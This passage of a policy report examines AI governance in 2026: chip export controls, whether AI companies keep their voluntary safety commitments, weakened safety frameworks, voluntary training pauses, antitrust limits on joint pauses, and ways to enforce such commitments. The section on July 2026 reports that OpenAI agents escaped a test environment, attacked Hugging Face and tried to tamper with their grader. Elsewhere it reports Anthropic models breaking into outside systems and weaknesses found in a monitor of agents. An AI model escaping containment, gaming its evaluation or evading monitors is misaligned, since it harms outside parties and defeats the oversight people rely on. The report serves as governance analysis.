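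Theories about states also don't easily explain Nvidia's role. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed Trump to allow sales to China, and the approvals for the H20 and H200 followed. Nvidia also lobbied against the November rule but lost, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). By then Huang had resigned after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that denies allegations of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's standing in Washington had changed between the approvals and the rule, while American power over chips had stayed much the same.

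Washington was also divided. The official announcement of the November rule states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although the Commerce Department issued it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split between agencies. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that Bessent had accused Lutnick of resisting tougher controls, and that Trump defended Lutnick for trying not to damage relations with China. The government approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and then restricted how many they could rent in Malaysia, which is easier to explain by which department was winning at the time than by a single American interest.

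Downloadable models weaken control over access most directly. After the June order, Anthropic tested Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes models for anyone to download. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these tests are right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to keep them from that capability.

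That will not hold for every capability. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag between open and closed models at three months for some abilities, but elsewhere in the same document they put it at more than six. They also expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the weights of models that could serve as weapons. An American order can delay a foreign user by roughly that lag, which might give a power company time to fix its software before attackers get an equally capable model.

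## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

The order that shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 was unusual, because governments have mostly asked AI companies for promises and left it to the companies to keep them. If institutions determine whether companies keep their promises, companies would be more likely to keep those that outsiders can check. If commercial position determines it, they would tend to keep the promises that cost little or help sales, and drop the others when rivals get close.

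### Who promised what

Seven companies signed eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about dangers, and to protect their model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody was responsible for monitoring these commitments.

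The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 are more strongly worded. Twenty companies have signed them, including China's MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, but not DeepSeek. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest clause, which commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves, so they decide when the clause applies.

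Access agreements let government testers examine a model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US institute in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government evaluate new models before release. CGTN (2026) described these agreements as renegotiated Biden-era deals. In June Trump ordered a wider system of pre-release review, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as voluntary. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model, but the signed version allows 30 after industry pushback, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

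The EU's code of practice is voluntary too, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, which carries fines. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It has four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it morally binding. In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by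 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), which will at least let outsiders see whether a company is late.

| Promise | Who signed | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Nobody | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Each company, against its own thresholds | Reputation |
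| US access agreements, 2024 and 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Government testers | The government's goodwill |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Most large developers, but not Meta | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord, 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Reputation |

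California has given some voluntary promises legal force. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The fine is also small for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, which takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

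### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 cases, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators, with scores ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI.

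Companies scored well where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they also do to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government. The paper's abstract gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent, while its results section gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores the paper describes.

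These scores can be too low or too high. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how, but it would score zero for saying nothing. Eight companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images. Without those marks, the average falls to about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues also credited Meta for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

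The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. An institutionalist could cite this as evidence that the forum helps. But its members include the largest developers, which probably had more staff for this work and more journalists watching them before they joined. The scores also can't show what any company would have done without signing, which was the complaint Downs and his co-authors made about treaties.

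One easily checked promise in the Seoul commitments is to publish a safety framework. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so, but none of the three Chinese companies had. Stelling and colleagues scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

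Most companies never promised what the criteria require, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise much more than they do by adopting practices that already exist. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry at once.

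### When the promise itself changes

A company can keep a commitment by weakening it first, and a compliance score from a single date will miss this. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to just under half if new commitments are also counted as changes.

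Zhu then checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. For 64 per cent of changes, the company did not clearly state what had changed and in which direction, and for 30 per cent it gave no hint at all. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. One weakness of the method is that Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes and to run the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. However, the texts are public, so anyone can repeat the work.

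The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Because the exception refers to rivals, it is strong evidence that commercial position influenced the decision. California's law did not prevent the change, since a developer that changes its framework only has to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

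In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who has since joined Anthropic, argued that early commitments should resemble the first release of a product, which a company tries out and improves. That is a reasonable defence of revising commitments, but a weaker defence of the direction Anthropic later took in its February revision. Zhu counted 56 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, 4 strengthened and 26 added.

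Laws that punish a company for breaking its own framework could make this worse by giving it a reason to promise less. There is little sign of that so far. The weakening share was 78 per cent in revisions before California's law took effect and 72 per cent afterwards, though Zhu had only a few revisions to compare.

### What moved the companies after July

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, and stopped work on its next model, Astra.

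The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and covered work aimed at deployment, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

No regulator had ordered either pause, and competition gave both companies a reason to keep going, so the incidents are the most likely cause. The companies may have feared the models themselves or only bad publicity, and the pauses would look the same either way. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got past its internet restrictions. But OpenAI had released newer versions of Astra by late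 November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier developer, then having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and then holding talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this commitment let others watch the company but did not slow it down.

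Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A rival's offer evidently influenced him, at least in part, which suggests that competition can sometimes raise standards. Amodei has said he uses this kind of competition deliberately. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. This tactic probably works best for practices that recruits notice and other companies can easily copy.

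*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two times evaluators tried the idea before the pledges. In March a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found vulnerabilities the company had not known about. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. By December the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, thezvi wrote, largely to protect their intellectual property.

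Anthropic slowed down on its own in November. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had triggered the delay, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead.

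This is the best evidence from 2026 of a company acting against its commercial interest. It fits the case in Fudenberg and Koh's model where a firm slows down alone because it thinks the danger is high enough. But it came nine months after Anthropic dropped its formal pledge to pause, so the written rule explains little of what happened. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

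### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). He had good reason to ask, because the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

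Even a court that agreed to weigh the benefits of a pause agreement between AI labs might refuse to count safety among them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on antitrust law itself. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state prosecutors can sue even if federal prosecutors choose not to.

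The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that decides alone to stop runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. A formal pact between companies is the riskiest arrangement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests every model and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend but still let one company's failed test hold back another's product. Felstead notes that notification, verification and penalties, which institutionalists recommend to governments, would make a pause work but would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

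An existing law on joint research offers partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter smaller-scale cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

Competition law limits joint restraint, but it can't explain why so little individual restraint has lasted. Anthropic could lawfully have kept its pledge in February, and Google could lawfully have waited in October. Companies that want a common pause can also lawfully ask for a statute requiring one, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. OpenAI has tried an approach that needs no agreement between companies. It published a measure of how its pretraining has improved over time, asked others to do the same, and suggested using the results to pace development. Each company could then respond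 to its rivals' published progress, though a court might still infer an agreement from their later conduct.

### Ways to make a promise enforceable

A licence would stop a company from releasing a model until the regulator is satisfied, whereas a government that relies on a company's promise has to discover a breach after the release. Amodei called in June for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he also proposed that Congress forbid using a newly trained frontier model to work on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this rule to itself.

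If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days and had to wait 90 days before using each one to help build the next, each model could help for only a quarter of the 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it could help for 88 per cent of them. Either rule would be hard for outsiders to check. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, argues that nobody can tell from outside whether the models in a data centre are building their successors, so somebody would have to be inside the company to check.

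Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its frontier AI law. Charnock and colleagues propose going further, with evaluators who work continuously and publish at least every quarter. The evaluators would control what they write, and the company could remove only sensitive information. They would report serious problems to the board, and to a government body if the company failed to act.

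How the auditor is paid is a problem in all these schemes. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture could lose a lot of income by upsetting Anthropic. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer a fee.

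Contracts can bind a company where no law does. A government that buys AI models could withhold payment until independent testers had finished, and a cloud company could refuse to train a model whose developer had skipped its tests. How well either works depends on how much the developer needs the government or the cloud company. If a government withholds $40 million and an early release is worth $200 million, the developer will release early. A cloud company can do more damage by cutting off compute, but it would lose a large customer, and some cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models.

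The World Health Organization (WHO) has used contracts to bind companies across borders. Under its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011), laboratories around the world share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers need these samples and must sign a contract with WHO to get them. Each company chooses at least two obligations from a list, which includes donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced and reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. Disputes can go to binding arbitration.

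This design addresses two weaknesses of the AI commitments, because the amount the company owes is measurable and the body it owes can bring a claim. An AI version might require a developer to reserve a tenth of its computing time for poorer countries, or to give every testing institute access a month before release.

It is less clear what the developer would get in return. WHO controls access to something that vaccine makers need, but AI safety institutes have nothing that OpenAI needs as badly. Governments could offer chips, electricity or market access, and then the countries that have these would set the terms, as Krasner would expect. A contract also can't stop the company's own government from interfering. No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether a government would let promised vaccines leave the country, and the June order showed how quickly Washington can cut foreigners off from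 a model.

### Do such rules protect the companies that ask for them?

The American Conservative accuses Amodei of building a cartel, arguing that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules he wants. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams let those developers write the rules and then shut others out. The economist George Stigler made the general argument decades ago that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit.

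Supporters reply that the rules should apply only to companies at the frontier. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, and the laws in California and Illinois place their main duties on large developers. A start-up with an ordinary model would not have to pay for an annual audit.

Exempting smaller companies from a 90-day waiting period would let them gain up to three months on the leaders, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Exemptions from audits and licences help less, because a company that grows into a serious challenger will face the full cost just as it reaches the frontier. Exemptions also don't change who writes the standards. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set best practices for their industry, and any company that reaches the frontier later may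 have to follow standards written by its competitors. Public money for testing would lower the cost for a new challenger, and a regulator could give smaller developers and outside researchers a vote on the standards.
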